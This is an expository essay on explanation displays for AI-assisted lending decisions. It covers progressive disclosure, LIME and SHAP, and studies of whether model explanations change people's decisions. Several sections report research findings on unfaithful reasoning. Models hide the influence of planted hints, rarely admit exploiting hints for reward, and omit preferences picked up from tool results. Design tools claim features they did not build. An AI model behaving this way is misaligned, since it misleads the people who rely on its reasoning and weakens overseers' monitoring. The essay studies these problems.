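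Another design choice is what the officer can do with a single step. The officer might open "missed payments" to see the dates and the lender, question it by sending a query to whoever supplied the data, or change it by entering a corrected value and getting a new score. Many displays only let the officer open a step, so an officer who finds an error has to raise it by email.

Finally, the bank has to decide whether to store the screen as the officer saw it, which is easy to overlook when the software generates a new explanation each time. A language model may produce different wording on every run, so a reviewer who reopens the case could read text that the officer never saw.

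### Two screens for one loan

Suppose the bank considers two designs. The one-line design shows "Decline, default risk 31%. Main factor: neighbourhood." The bank stores the score and the decision and sends the applicant a letter naming the main factor.

The layered design opens with the same line plus the 25% cut-off. A click shows the list of factors. Clicking on a factor shows the record behind it, where the officer can enter a different value and see how the score changes. The system stores the screen, a list of the panels the officer opened and the reason the officer typed. The applicant's letter links to the facts and the rule the bank relied on, with a form for corrections.

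The table counts the actions each person needs, starting from the open screen, letter or case file.

| Who | What they want to find out | One-line reason | Layered view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | What counted most? | 0 | 0 |
| Officer | How close was the case to the cut-off? | Not available | 0 |
| Officer | How much did the missed payments add? | Not available | 1 |
| Officer | When did the applicant miss them? | Search the file | 2 |
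| Officer | What would the advice be with an average neighbourhood? | Not available | 3 |
| Applicant | What counted most? | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant | Which facts did the bank use? | Write to the bank and wait | 1 |
| Applicant | How can I correct one? | No route given | 2 |
| Reviewer | What was on the officer's screen? | Not available | 1 |
| Reviewer | Did the officer open the payment record? | Ask the officer | 1 |
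| Reviewer | Why did the officer agree? | Ask the officer | 1, then ask the officer |

The layered view does better on almost every row, but it takes three actions to reach what is probably the most important fact about this case, that an average neighbourhood would have changed the advice. The officer also has to think of the question first, which someone with forty applications in the queue is unlikely to do. Which facts are on the top layer seems to matter more than how many layers there are. A better first screen would include the line "With an average neighbourhood: 22%, approve".

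The reviewer's rows also need some caution, because an officer can open a panel without reading it, and officers who know that the bank logs their clicks may open panels just to have the clicks recorded.

### Progressive disclosure and its evidence

The layered view is a case of progressive disclosure, which is much older than explainable AI. Designers of the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and of early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed applying it to explanations. For a patient's risk score, they would start with the score and a short sentence. The user could then ask for the factors that contributed most, then similar patients and their outcomes, and eventually a tool for changing the patient's details and seeing how the risk changes.

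The proposal came out of experiments with the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Its model assigns a weight to each of 600 words and combines the weights of the words it finds. On average, its rating differs from the writer's own by about 16 points out of 100. One version of the page shows only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also colours each word by its weight, which exposes nearly all of the model's workings.

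Seventy-four people tried two versions of the interface, one with coloured words and one with a plain gauge. Beforehand, they expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 on which they would rather use, and they trusted the two equally. Thirteen people complained that the colours distracted them, though a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said they did so because it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions ran the same word-by-word model, but the plain gauge revealed less about it, which let these people imagine a more sophisticated system.

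To find out when transparency helps, Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, randomly assigned 41 people to one version or the other. They measured the gap between each person's rating of their own writing and the rating they thought the E-meter had given it. Then they asked how accurate the E-meter was. Among people who saw only the gauge, a larger gap went with a lower accuracy rating almost without exception (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The equation they fitted was approximately:

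Perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × colours + 1.06 × gap × colours

Here "colours" is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for the rest. With no gap, the colours lower the predicted rating from 7.0 to 5.6. With a gap of three points, they raise it from 1.8 to 3.5. So the word-level display reassured people who thought the E-meter had misjudged them, but unsettled people who thought it was working.

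The comments help explain why. One participant had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the page rated "thrilled" as very positive. Both papers draw on twelve interviews with students. One student had assumed that the gauge showed the ratio of positive to negative words, but became less sure after seeing the colours. Several were puzzled that "I" counted as slightly negative, although psychologists have found that people in low moods use it more.

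Springer and Whittaker conclude that a system should start simple and let users ask for more. Whether that is the right design depends on the display's purpose. People are the best judges of their own feelings, so those who saw only the gauge tended to call it accurate when it was. The coloured words weakened this link between actual and perceived accuracy, which would be a problem on a loan officer's screen. But the people who lost confidence had often learned something true about the model. If it can't handle "not thrilled", it will misread other texts, even if its overall rating of this one was accurate.

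Explaining a recommendation only when users ask can leave errors unnoticed. Springer and Whittaker point out that people are content with rough theories unless a decision matters a great deal to them or something looks odd. An officer who already leans towards refusing has little reason to open the factor list behind "decline", and so won't discover that the address decided it. Progressive disclosure might make people more willing to accept intelligent systems, as Springer and Whittaker hope, but partly because satisfied users wouldn't see the errors.

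They did not test the full sequence of layers. The closest test was a single button in the student interviews, labelled "How was this rating calculated?", which showed the coloured words. One student pressed it, looked at the colours and tried to press it again, hoping for bullet points on why the system worked as it did.

*Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design* (Muralidhar, 2025) presents layered mock-ups for two commercial products. The first, for the AI writing feature in the text editor Notion, led users through highlighted keywords from their prompt, a video on how language models represent words, a word cloud and suggestions for a better prompt. About 87% of the thirty volunteers thought the final version improved on the earlier one. The volunteers rated the transparency of the final version's first screen as low, but by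 the last screen all of them rated it medium or higher.

The participants probably learned little about Notion. The mock-up included a sliding bar that showed the system's transparency as low, medium or high and moved up as users clicked through, so the interface in effect gave them the answer to the question Muralidhar then asked. Muralidhar's method chose the highlighted keywords by picking out nouns, verbs and adjectives in the prompt and looking for prominent words in the output, so the keywords did not come from inside Notion's model. No participant showed curiosity during the interviews about how the system had chosen the keywords.

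The second product was Docus, which suggests diagnoses from the symptoms a person types in. Muralidhar surveyed 50 members of the public and interviewed eight clinicians and eight medical students. Most liked getting the information in small pieces, but the list of diagnostic tests alarmed all the doctors, so Muralidhar moved it to the end. Several doctors still thought that patients would see too much and become anxious, though the students disagreed. One member of the public thought that the step-by-step screens added to the stress. Both doctors and students liked the diagrams linking symptoms to diseases, although Muralidhar admits that the diagrams were still inaccurate after a revision.

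Both sets of studies mostly measured how accurate, transparent or useful people thought a system was. No participant had to accept or refuse recommendations with known right answers. The results are a reasonable guide to what annoys or reassures people, but they don't show whether layers lead to better decisions.

### Which questions users want answered

A designer also needs to know what to put in the layers. In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vorm asked graduate students in human-computer interaction to read five short stories about invented systems, including one that picks job candidates and one that recommends cancer treatments. Each story ended with a recommendation to follow or ignore. The students wrote the questions they would want to ask on sticky notes, then worked together to sort the notes into groups.

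They ended up with seven kinds of information: the data, uncertainty, logic, reliability, personalisation, the system's confidence, and how other people had responded to similar advice. Overall they most wanted to know about data, logic and confidence. A typical question about data was "How current is the data used in making this recommendation?" Uncertainty and confidence became more important when a lot was at stake.

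The students' priorities also depended on the person's role. They gave more weight to uncertainty for a professional deciding about someone else, such as the loan officer. They gave more weight to the system's past performance, and to whether the output was based on the person's own data, for someone affected by the decision, such as a loan applicant.

A factor list shows only the model's logic. The officer can see that income lowered the score without learning that the income figure is two years old, or that the model often misjudges self-employed people. Putting a date next to each input would take little work and would answer one of the most common questions.

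This is weak evidence for anything more detailed. The students imagined themselves as doctors and patients, and their heated discussion of roles reached little agreement. Vorm's summary table also puts correcting the system among the least wanted features, but the discussion calls it highly desirable. Vorm did not examine whether people would rather receive information unprompted or ask for it.

### How chatbots present their reasoning

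The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that software routes a reasoning trace into a separate stream from the final answer. Developers could therefore show users the whole trace, but over the past two years they have mostly moved toward showing less of it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace to developers who built products on it, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Google made a similar change to its Gemini models. After developers noticed that the raw text had disappeared, a reply in the forum thread *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)* confirmed the change and pointed them to optional summaries, which Google describes as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

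According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting currently returns the model's raw reasoning trace. Developers can instead see a summary written by a different model, which the newer Claude models hide unless the developer requests it. Developers also receive the full trace in encrypted form, which they can't read but can send back so that the model can continue where it left off. On several models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

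Anthropic's reasons in that guide are that summarizing prevents misuse and that leaving out the summary makes the answer arrive sooner. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* specifies that the main worry is distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output, here without permission. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks.

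OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a mid-2026 guide, describes much the same arrangement: hidden traces, encrypted copies and summaries for developers who request them. It gives no reason for hiding the traces. Vercel, which resells access to many models, also documents optional summaries for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Raw traces are available from gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run, but not from the models OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass these traces on.

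These guides are for developers, and the companies' own chat apps are separate products. In both, users see only what the product's makers show them, and the amount can change without notice. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex complained in the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that the summaries had vanished. After a partial fix, one user gave Codex a puzzle about finding a fake coin and got five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". When the same puzzle was sent through the paid developer interface, the summary came back as whole paragraphs.

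A summary's usefulness depends a good deal on the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary is three lines of division that end in 21, and a reader can check each line without knowing anything about the model. In OpenAI's example, the task is to name the capital of France. The summary says that the answer is well known and mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm, which gives the reader nothing to verify. A summary such as "the applicant's history suggests elevated risk" would be closer to the OpenAI example, unless it cited particular entries in the file.

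For a bank, the encryption is a bigger obstacle than the style. If the officer's assistant runs on one of these hosted models, the bank can store the summary the officer read, but neither the officer nor an auditor can compare it with the original trace. With a downloadable model, the bank could store the trace itself, but it would have to run the model and probably settle for a weaker one.

### What disclosure costs

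The credit model's vendor has a worry similar to Anthropic's, that a competitor who collected enough factor lists could in principle work out roughly how the model weighs its inputs. The usual compromise is to give full access to a few people under a duty of confidentiality. Muralidhar's mock-up followed this principle, with a regular mode for users and a "transparent mode" for experts and auditors, and it gave users no way to move from the first to the second. Such an arrangement shows applicants less than it shows experts and auditors, even though applicants have the most at stake.

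Showing the evidence for a recommendation can compromise privacy because that evidence may be about somebody else. A panel of similar cases contains other customers' finances, which the officer may be entitled to see but the applicant is not. Anthropic notes that reasoning traces can also contain private information, and on some recent models only the account that created a trace, or a linked account, can use that trace. Storing the screens gives the bank another copy of the applicant's data to protect.

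Disclosure also encourages people to game the system. Seventeen of the 41 E-meter users in Springer and Whittaker's experiment admitted changing their writing to influence the gauge, even though nothing was at stake. One of Muralidhar's medical interviewees worried that patients who could edit their symptoms would try to make a mild complaint look serious. A loan applicant who learns that the neighbourhood added nine points could apply using a cousin's address.

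An applicant who pays off a debt after reading the refusal letter is doing what the lender wants. Gaming the model is mainly a danger when it uses proxies that people can change without changing the risk. If a lender is afraid to disclose a factor for this reason, it should probably ask whether the factor should carry that much weight.

Progressive disclosure directly addresses overload. Even with the E-meter's small vocabulary, some students wanted the page to highlight only the most emotional words. Muralidhar tried showing Notion users numerical similarities between words, but they were no more popular in a bar chart than in a table. Cutting the list to the top few factors helps, but makes the "other" category larger.

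### Designs that look transparent but steer the user

Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, warns that providers can use explanations to deceive. One example is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content, as in "We declined your application because it did not meet our criteria." Chromik also applies the idea of dark patterns, designs that work against the user's interests, to explanation displays. One is information overload. For example, a bank could comply with a request for reasons by sending the applicant two hundred factors in alphabetical order.

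Interface features can influence users even when they offer no real control or transparency. Springer and Whittaker cite one experiment in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied with their news feed, and another in which animations that only simulated transparency left people overconfident in a system that was making mistakes.

An accurate display can mislead in a similar way. Chromik and several co-authors showed a common type of factor list to 40 participants in think-aloud sessions and 107 in an online study. They then tested participants' understanding, for example by asking them to explain the system in their own words and predict its output. On average, participants rated their own understanding lower as they went through the tests. Those who relied on quick impressions understood less than those who thought carefully, but believed they understood more and were more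 confident in their predictions. An officer who glances at a factor list may well overestimate their understanding in the same way, and ordinary work includes no test to correct it.

Muralidhar's Docus mock-up openly steered people with emojis meant to convey sympathy and prompts to seek outside help. Many participants found the emojis insensitive and liked the prompts better. Muralidhar counted the prompts as explanation techniques, but they explain nothing about the diagnosis, though seeing a doctor may be excellent advice.

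A loan officer's screen is more likely to steer the officer through its layout. If "accept" takes one click and "override" opens a form that requires a comment, a busy officer has a reason to agree whatever the factors are. Listing two missed payments in the first layer and ten years of steady employment in the second has a similar effect, even though every line is accurate. A designer can check for both problems by counting the clicks needed to agree and to disagree, and by making sure evidence against a recommendation is as easy to reach as evidence for it.

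## Do the displayed steps match what the model did?

A factor list can be easy to find and read and still misdescribe the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An officer who opens that line and checks the applicant's work history learns about the applicant, but not about why the software recommended refusal. Inspecting a step informs the user about the model only if the step is faithful, meaning it matches what determined the output.

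Some models are simple enough to display in full, such as the three-term credit formula in Tajouri and colleagues. For an applicant with an income of 1, a credit history of 1 and two recent defaults, the screen can show −0.2, −0.3 and +1.0, which add up to the score. Because the model computes the score using the displayed rule, the display can only be wrong if it has a bug, such as a label on the wrong term.

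Post-hoc methods can generate explanations for models that can't be displayed this way, but someone then has to check how well those explanations match the model.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one refusal, LIME generates many variations on the applicant, with slightly more debt or a shorter credit history, and runs each through the bank's model. It then fits a short formula to the results, counting the variations closest to the real applicant most heavily. The officer sees the weights in that formula. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works even if the vendor keeps the model secret.

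Suppose debt does not affect the bank's risk estimate until it exceeds 40% of income, after which each further percentage point adds one point of risk. An applicant has debts of 50% of income and a risk of 31%. LIME would show that each point of debt adds a point of risk, which is correct for this applicant and similar ones. But if the officer used the same formula to estimate the applicant's risk with debts of 20%, it would subtract 30 points and give 1%, while the bank's model would give 21%.

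For a second applicant whose debts are 20% of income, LIME would report that debt makes no difference, which is also correct. A third applicant, at exactly 40%, would get a poor explanation because the straight line has to average a flat stretch and a slope. It would give debt a weight of roughly half a point, which is too high for the flat stretch and too low for the slope.

### SHAP: shares of a prediction

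SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the prediction among the factors. In game theory, these values divide a joint gain or cost among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with two friends splitting the fare for a shared ride.

Another applicant with a risk of 31% has heavy debts and lives in a neighbourhood that the model rates badly. The model gives a risk of 10% with neither factor, 16% with the debt alone, 20% with the neighbourhood alone and 31% with both. How much of the 21-point rise is due to debt depends on which factor is added first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

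| Order | Debt adds | Neighbourhood adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 6 (from 10 to 16) | 15 (from 16 to 31) |
| Neighbourhood first | 11 (from 20 to 31) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average (the SHAP share) | 8.5 | 12.5 |

The shares add up to exactly 31 (10 + 8.5 + 12.5). The officer can also see from them that the neighbourhood counted for more than the debt, which is a good reason to examine this recommendation more closely.

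If the applicant lived somewhere average, the risk would fall by 15 points, from 31% to 16%, though readers could easily mistake "+12.5" for the size of that fall. On their own, the two factors add 6 and 10 points. Another 5 points arise only when both are present, and SHAP gives half of them to each factor.

This averaging can hide what an applicant most needs to know. In a second model, unlike the one above, either factor alone causes most of the harm to the application.

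| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither factor | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with debt alone | 16% | 23% |
| Risk with neighbourhood alone | 20% | 27% |
| Risk with both | 31% | 31% |
| SHAP share for debt | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| SHAP share for neighbourhood | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Advice if the applicant clears the debt (cut-off 25%) | Approve | Decline |

The officer would see the same display for both models, but clearing the debt would get the applicant the loan only with the first model.

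To score an application "without" a factor, the software also has to choose what to put in its place, because a model that uses a debt figure can't score an application that lacks one. The software typically uses values from other applicants, and different values can produce different shares. With thirty factors instead of two, there are more than a billion combinations, so the software often uses only a sample of them. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant, with different random seeds, can produce different lists of important features.

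Even exact shares explain only what the software did. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The neighbourhood's 12.5 points help answer the first question, but they don't show that living there makes anyone less likely to repay.

### A rationalisation of one output?

Babic and colleagues object that both methods only rationalise a single output, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. LIME's formula would also have refused this applicant, but the bank didn't use that formula. Babic and colleagues add that people who later discover an explanation was unfaithful become more disillusioned with the system.

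Defenders of LIME can reply that it was not meant to follow the model's whole curve. Ribeiro and Singh describe their explanations as faithful, but the simple model is learned locally, around a single prediction. If the bank's model treats debt differently at 20% and at 50% of income, applicants at those two levels should get different explanations. The local formula also doesn't have to be a straight line. *FAT Forensics* (2019), which presents a software toolbox for examining models, compares a linear approximation with a decision tree on artificial data known as "two moons", and the tree follows the model's boundary more closely. A bank can also measure the fit by generating new variations on the applicant's data and comparing the simple formula's answers with the model's.

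The reply seems right, provided that someone measures the fit and the screen shows how far it extends. An officer who sees only a list of weights could easily make the 1% mistake.

The objection is also less convincing against SHAP than against LIME, because all four risk figures in the two-factor example came from the bank's model. The problem is that averaging discards the individual figures. If the officer wants to know whether the neighbourhood made the difference, the screen could show one of them: "With an average neighbourhood: 16%, approve". Anyone with access to the model can confirm that line by running the model again.

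Lines like that can still mislead by what they omit. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender telling a refused applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. Everything on her screen accurately reflects the model, but the lender leaves out the most important fact, which is that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

### Planting a hint

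A reasoning trace is easy to read because it is in plain English, but this also makes it hard to test, since there is no sum to check it against. Researchers instead change something in the question that should not affect the answer, then look for any mention of it in the trace.

Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The faithfulness score is the proportion of switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint. Young excluded answers that didn't switch, because there was no influence to report.

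*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known results. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a trace's length is not a sign of its faithfulness. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

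Young's scores are higher, averaging 69.7% across 10,276 switched answers. They range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to a model's size. DeepSeek-R1, the model both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgment, and the hosted model may have changed between the studies.

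The scoring criterion matters a great deal because a second language model usually applies it. Young scored the same traces in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second accepted any trace containing certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint was | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
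|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace that mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for choosing C passes the phrase test but can fail the stricter one. The stricter test is more useful to an officer, because finding "The branch manager favours refusal" in a trace doesn't show that the manager's view decided the matter.

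Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of what precedes it. A user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, and a summary of the trace could also omit it.

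*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, tightens the method by using only questions that the model gets right without the hint. A switch to the hinted wrong answer is then less likely to be an ordinary error. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

In office software, a model may be influenced by an email or a customer file rather than by a professor's hint planted in a quiz. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested that situation on 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The hints are the user's preferences, such as a political leaning in a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appears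 either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as though the model had looked it up. It is either stated outright or left for the model to infer from sources such as emails or browsing history.

Gema and colleagues also require the trace to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. On all 15 models, traces stated this intention less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B.

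So if a lending assistant searched the officer's old emails and picked up from them a bias against lending to restaurants, it would be in the condition where traces did worst. The officer would probably not see that bias listed among the reasons.

Asking models for better records helped only some of them. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. They counted how often an answer followed a preference but the trace didn't record that decision. The gap in this rate between preferences from a tool and preferences in the user's message narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces became less complete for preferences in the user's message.

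The absolute rates need some caution because an answer counts as following the preference if it takes the preferred side, and with only two sides, some answers would do so anyway. In those cases, the preference had no influence for the trace to record. If preferences that come through a tool sway the models less, such cases would make up a larger share of the answers counted, which would account for part of the difference.

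### Which steps changed the answer?

A trace that mentions every influence could still mislead readers about which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered in traces from small models, mostly on maths problems. They cut a trace off after each step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and calculated the proportion of runs that reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that proportion when the step is added.

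In one geometry problem, the trace contains two lines about a possible mistake. The first is a suggestion to check the problem's setup, and it has no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. The second is a suggestion to check the coordinates of point A, which uncovers a sign error and raises that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Readers can't tell from the wording of the two lines which one mattered.

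Such steps are rare. In solutions by the smallest model, only about 2% of steps shifted the chance by more than ten points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best of them did better than random guessing, but fell far short of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Special training helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on correct ones.

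This is a problem for any interface that highlights the "key steps" in a trace. If another model chose those steps by reading the text, the highlighting is mostly guesswork.

Du and colleagues also planted hints, using 100 stories about personal conflicts in which the model had to decide whether the author was in the wrong. At least one step changed the likely verdict in 58% of the traces without a hint, but in only 15% of those with one. In most of the hinted cases, the verdict was largely settled before the first line of the trace, so a trace could mention the hint and pass Young's test even if none of its steps affected the verdict.

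However, a step that scores zero may still contribute to the answer. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. A capable model will complete the calculation from any starting point, so no single step raises its chances of doing so, but it still has to work out each part.

Monitors oversee AI systems partly by reading their reasoning text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

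### When the reasoning describes something the tool didn't build

With some software, users can compare the displayed reasoning with the finished product. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five tools that build web pages from a written request: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. These tools describe their design choices as they work. A typical description might include a three-column grid, readable contrast and tabs that work from the keyboard.

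The researchers gave each tool the same 24 tasks, which produced 120 interfaces. They extracted every claim specific enough to check, leaving out vague ones such as "user-friendly". Two evaluators then checked each claim against the result and scored it 1 if it was fully implemented, 0.5 if partly implemented and 0 if absent.

Scores averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude. Imteyaz and colleagues summarise the average as roughly a quarter of the stated reasoning going unimplemented, but it could also mean that half of the claims were only partly carried out.

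Claims about behaviour scored lowest, averaging 0.66 on tasks about how the page responds to its user, compared with 0.81 on tasks about styling. These failures are also the hardest to notice, because a missing keyboard shortcut, unlike a wrong colour, shows up only when somebody tries it. A product manager who reads the description and glances at the page might approve it because of features it doesn't have. The study didn't test how often this happens.

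A tool can also do what it described and still miss what the task called for. The researchers scored whether each page followed two design principles that its task called for but didn't name. Claude, which most often did what it described, followed 54% of these principles, and ChatGPT followed 73%. On the behavioural tasks, four of the five tools followed 6% or fewer.

*Design Theater* compares the text with the product, whereas the hint tests try to compare the text with what produced the answer. A tool could build everything it described and still give reasons that had no effect on the design. Users, however, can only compare the text with the product. For example, if a lending assistant's trace includes "I checked two years of payment records", the log of its tool calls will show whether it opened them.

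### What an unfaithful trace is good for

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats the faithfulness of a trace and its validity as separate things to evaluate. Written steps are useful partly because an observer can inspect, check and reuse them. If every line of the division in Anthropic's example is correct, so is the answer, even if the model had memorised it and didn't use the working to reach it.

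The same can happen with a loan. Suppose the trace lists missed payments in March and April, and cites section 4 of the lending policy as requiring refusal after two missed payments in a year. The officer can look up the payments and the policy. If both are as described, the bank's policy supports the refusal, whatever determined the model's output. This is the sound part of the philosophical argument that a decision can be justified without explaining how the model produced its output.

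It works here because the policy determines the decision. If section 4 only told officers to "take missed payments into account", the trace could be accurate in every line and still omit any factors that favour approval.

Even a complete and correct argument can't serve as a record of why the system acted. If the model recommended refusal because of the applicant's address, but the trace cited the missed payments, the officer's check would succeed, and the refusal might well be correct. But an auditor searching a year of stored traces for signs that addresses influenced decisions would find only payments cited, and an engineer using the same traces to correct the model would correct the wrong thing.

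A bank that stores traces should therefore label them as the text the model produced, and avoid a heading such as "reasons for the decision". To find out whether the address mattered, the auditor would still need to compare pairs of applications that differ only in the address. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to submit both versions many times.

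## Do explanations of predictions help people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

An accurate list of factors helps an applicant only if it leads the officer to a better decision. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers and advice from a model that is sometimes wrong. Some participants see explanations and others see only the advice. Most of these experiments use laypeople and a model that predicts something like income or loan repayment. Explanations typically make people accept more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and improve their accuracy slightly or not at all.

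### Measuring acceptance and discrimination

Suppose a user decides 100 cases, each with two options, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The model is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Accuracy | 74% | 79% |
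| Discrimination | 30 points | 10 points |
| d' | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Accuracy rises by five points here, but discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, falls by two thirds. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations work. But a user who accepted all 100 recommendations unread would score 80%, which is better than either column. Accuracy rises here because the explanations make the user more compliant and the model is right four times out of five.

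Discrimination has a weakness too, because someone who accepts nearly everything has little room to treat right and wrong advice differently. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise, has a measure that allows for this, called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Without explanations, d' is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, and with them it is 1.645 − 1.036 = 0.61. Someone who accepts advice at random has a d' of zero.

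d' helps to separate a user's willingness to accept advice from their skill at judging it. If the user had kept a d' of 0.84 and only become more willing to accept advice, accepting 95% of the right advice would have meant accepting about 79% of the wrong advice. Discrimination would then have fallen to 16 points. Most of the fall in the example therefore comes from greater willingness, and only the last six points from poorer judgement. Those six points amount to about one of the 20 cases with wrong advice, so a real experiment would need far more cases to detect them.

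With explanations, the user rejects 12 fewer correct recommendations and accepts 7 more wrong ones. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.7 times (12 divided by 7) as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

In all these figures, users still get credit for accepting advice that matched what they already thought. A group led by Max Schemmer therefore proposed two measures that take into account people's answers before they saw the advice. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong.

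*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides the data needed for these measures. It analyses the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants switched to the model's answer 48% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and 34% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. They therefore kept 66% of their right answers when the model was wrong, which is their relative self-reliance.

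An intervention can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with lists of factors. They lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but as in the table above, people followed the model more both when they should have and when they shouldn't have.

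### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking people how far they trust or rely on a system is a poor substitute for measuring whether they follow the right advice, though it is much easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between what people reported and how often they followed the advice was only 0.43, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether people followed the right advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence also tended to report relying on the system less, while those who used the explanations tended to report relying on it more. A design team that wanted high ratings might therefore drop the evidence and keep the explanations.

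People may not distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate each of a series of model predictions about skin lesions on all three. The ratings were nearly interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

People's confidence in their own answers seems somewhat more informative. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) found that participants were more often right when they felt surer (a correlation of 0.48). Adding explanations to the model's predictions did not make them surer.

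### What counts as right advice?

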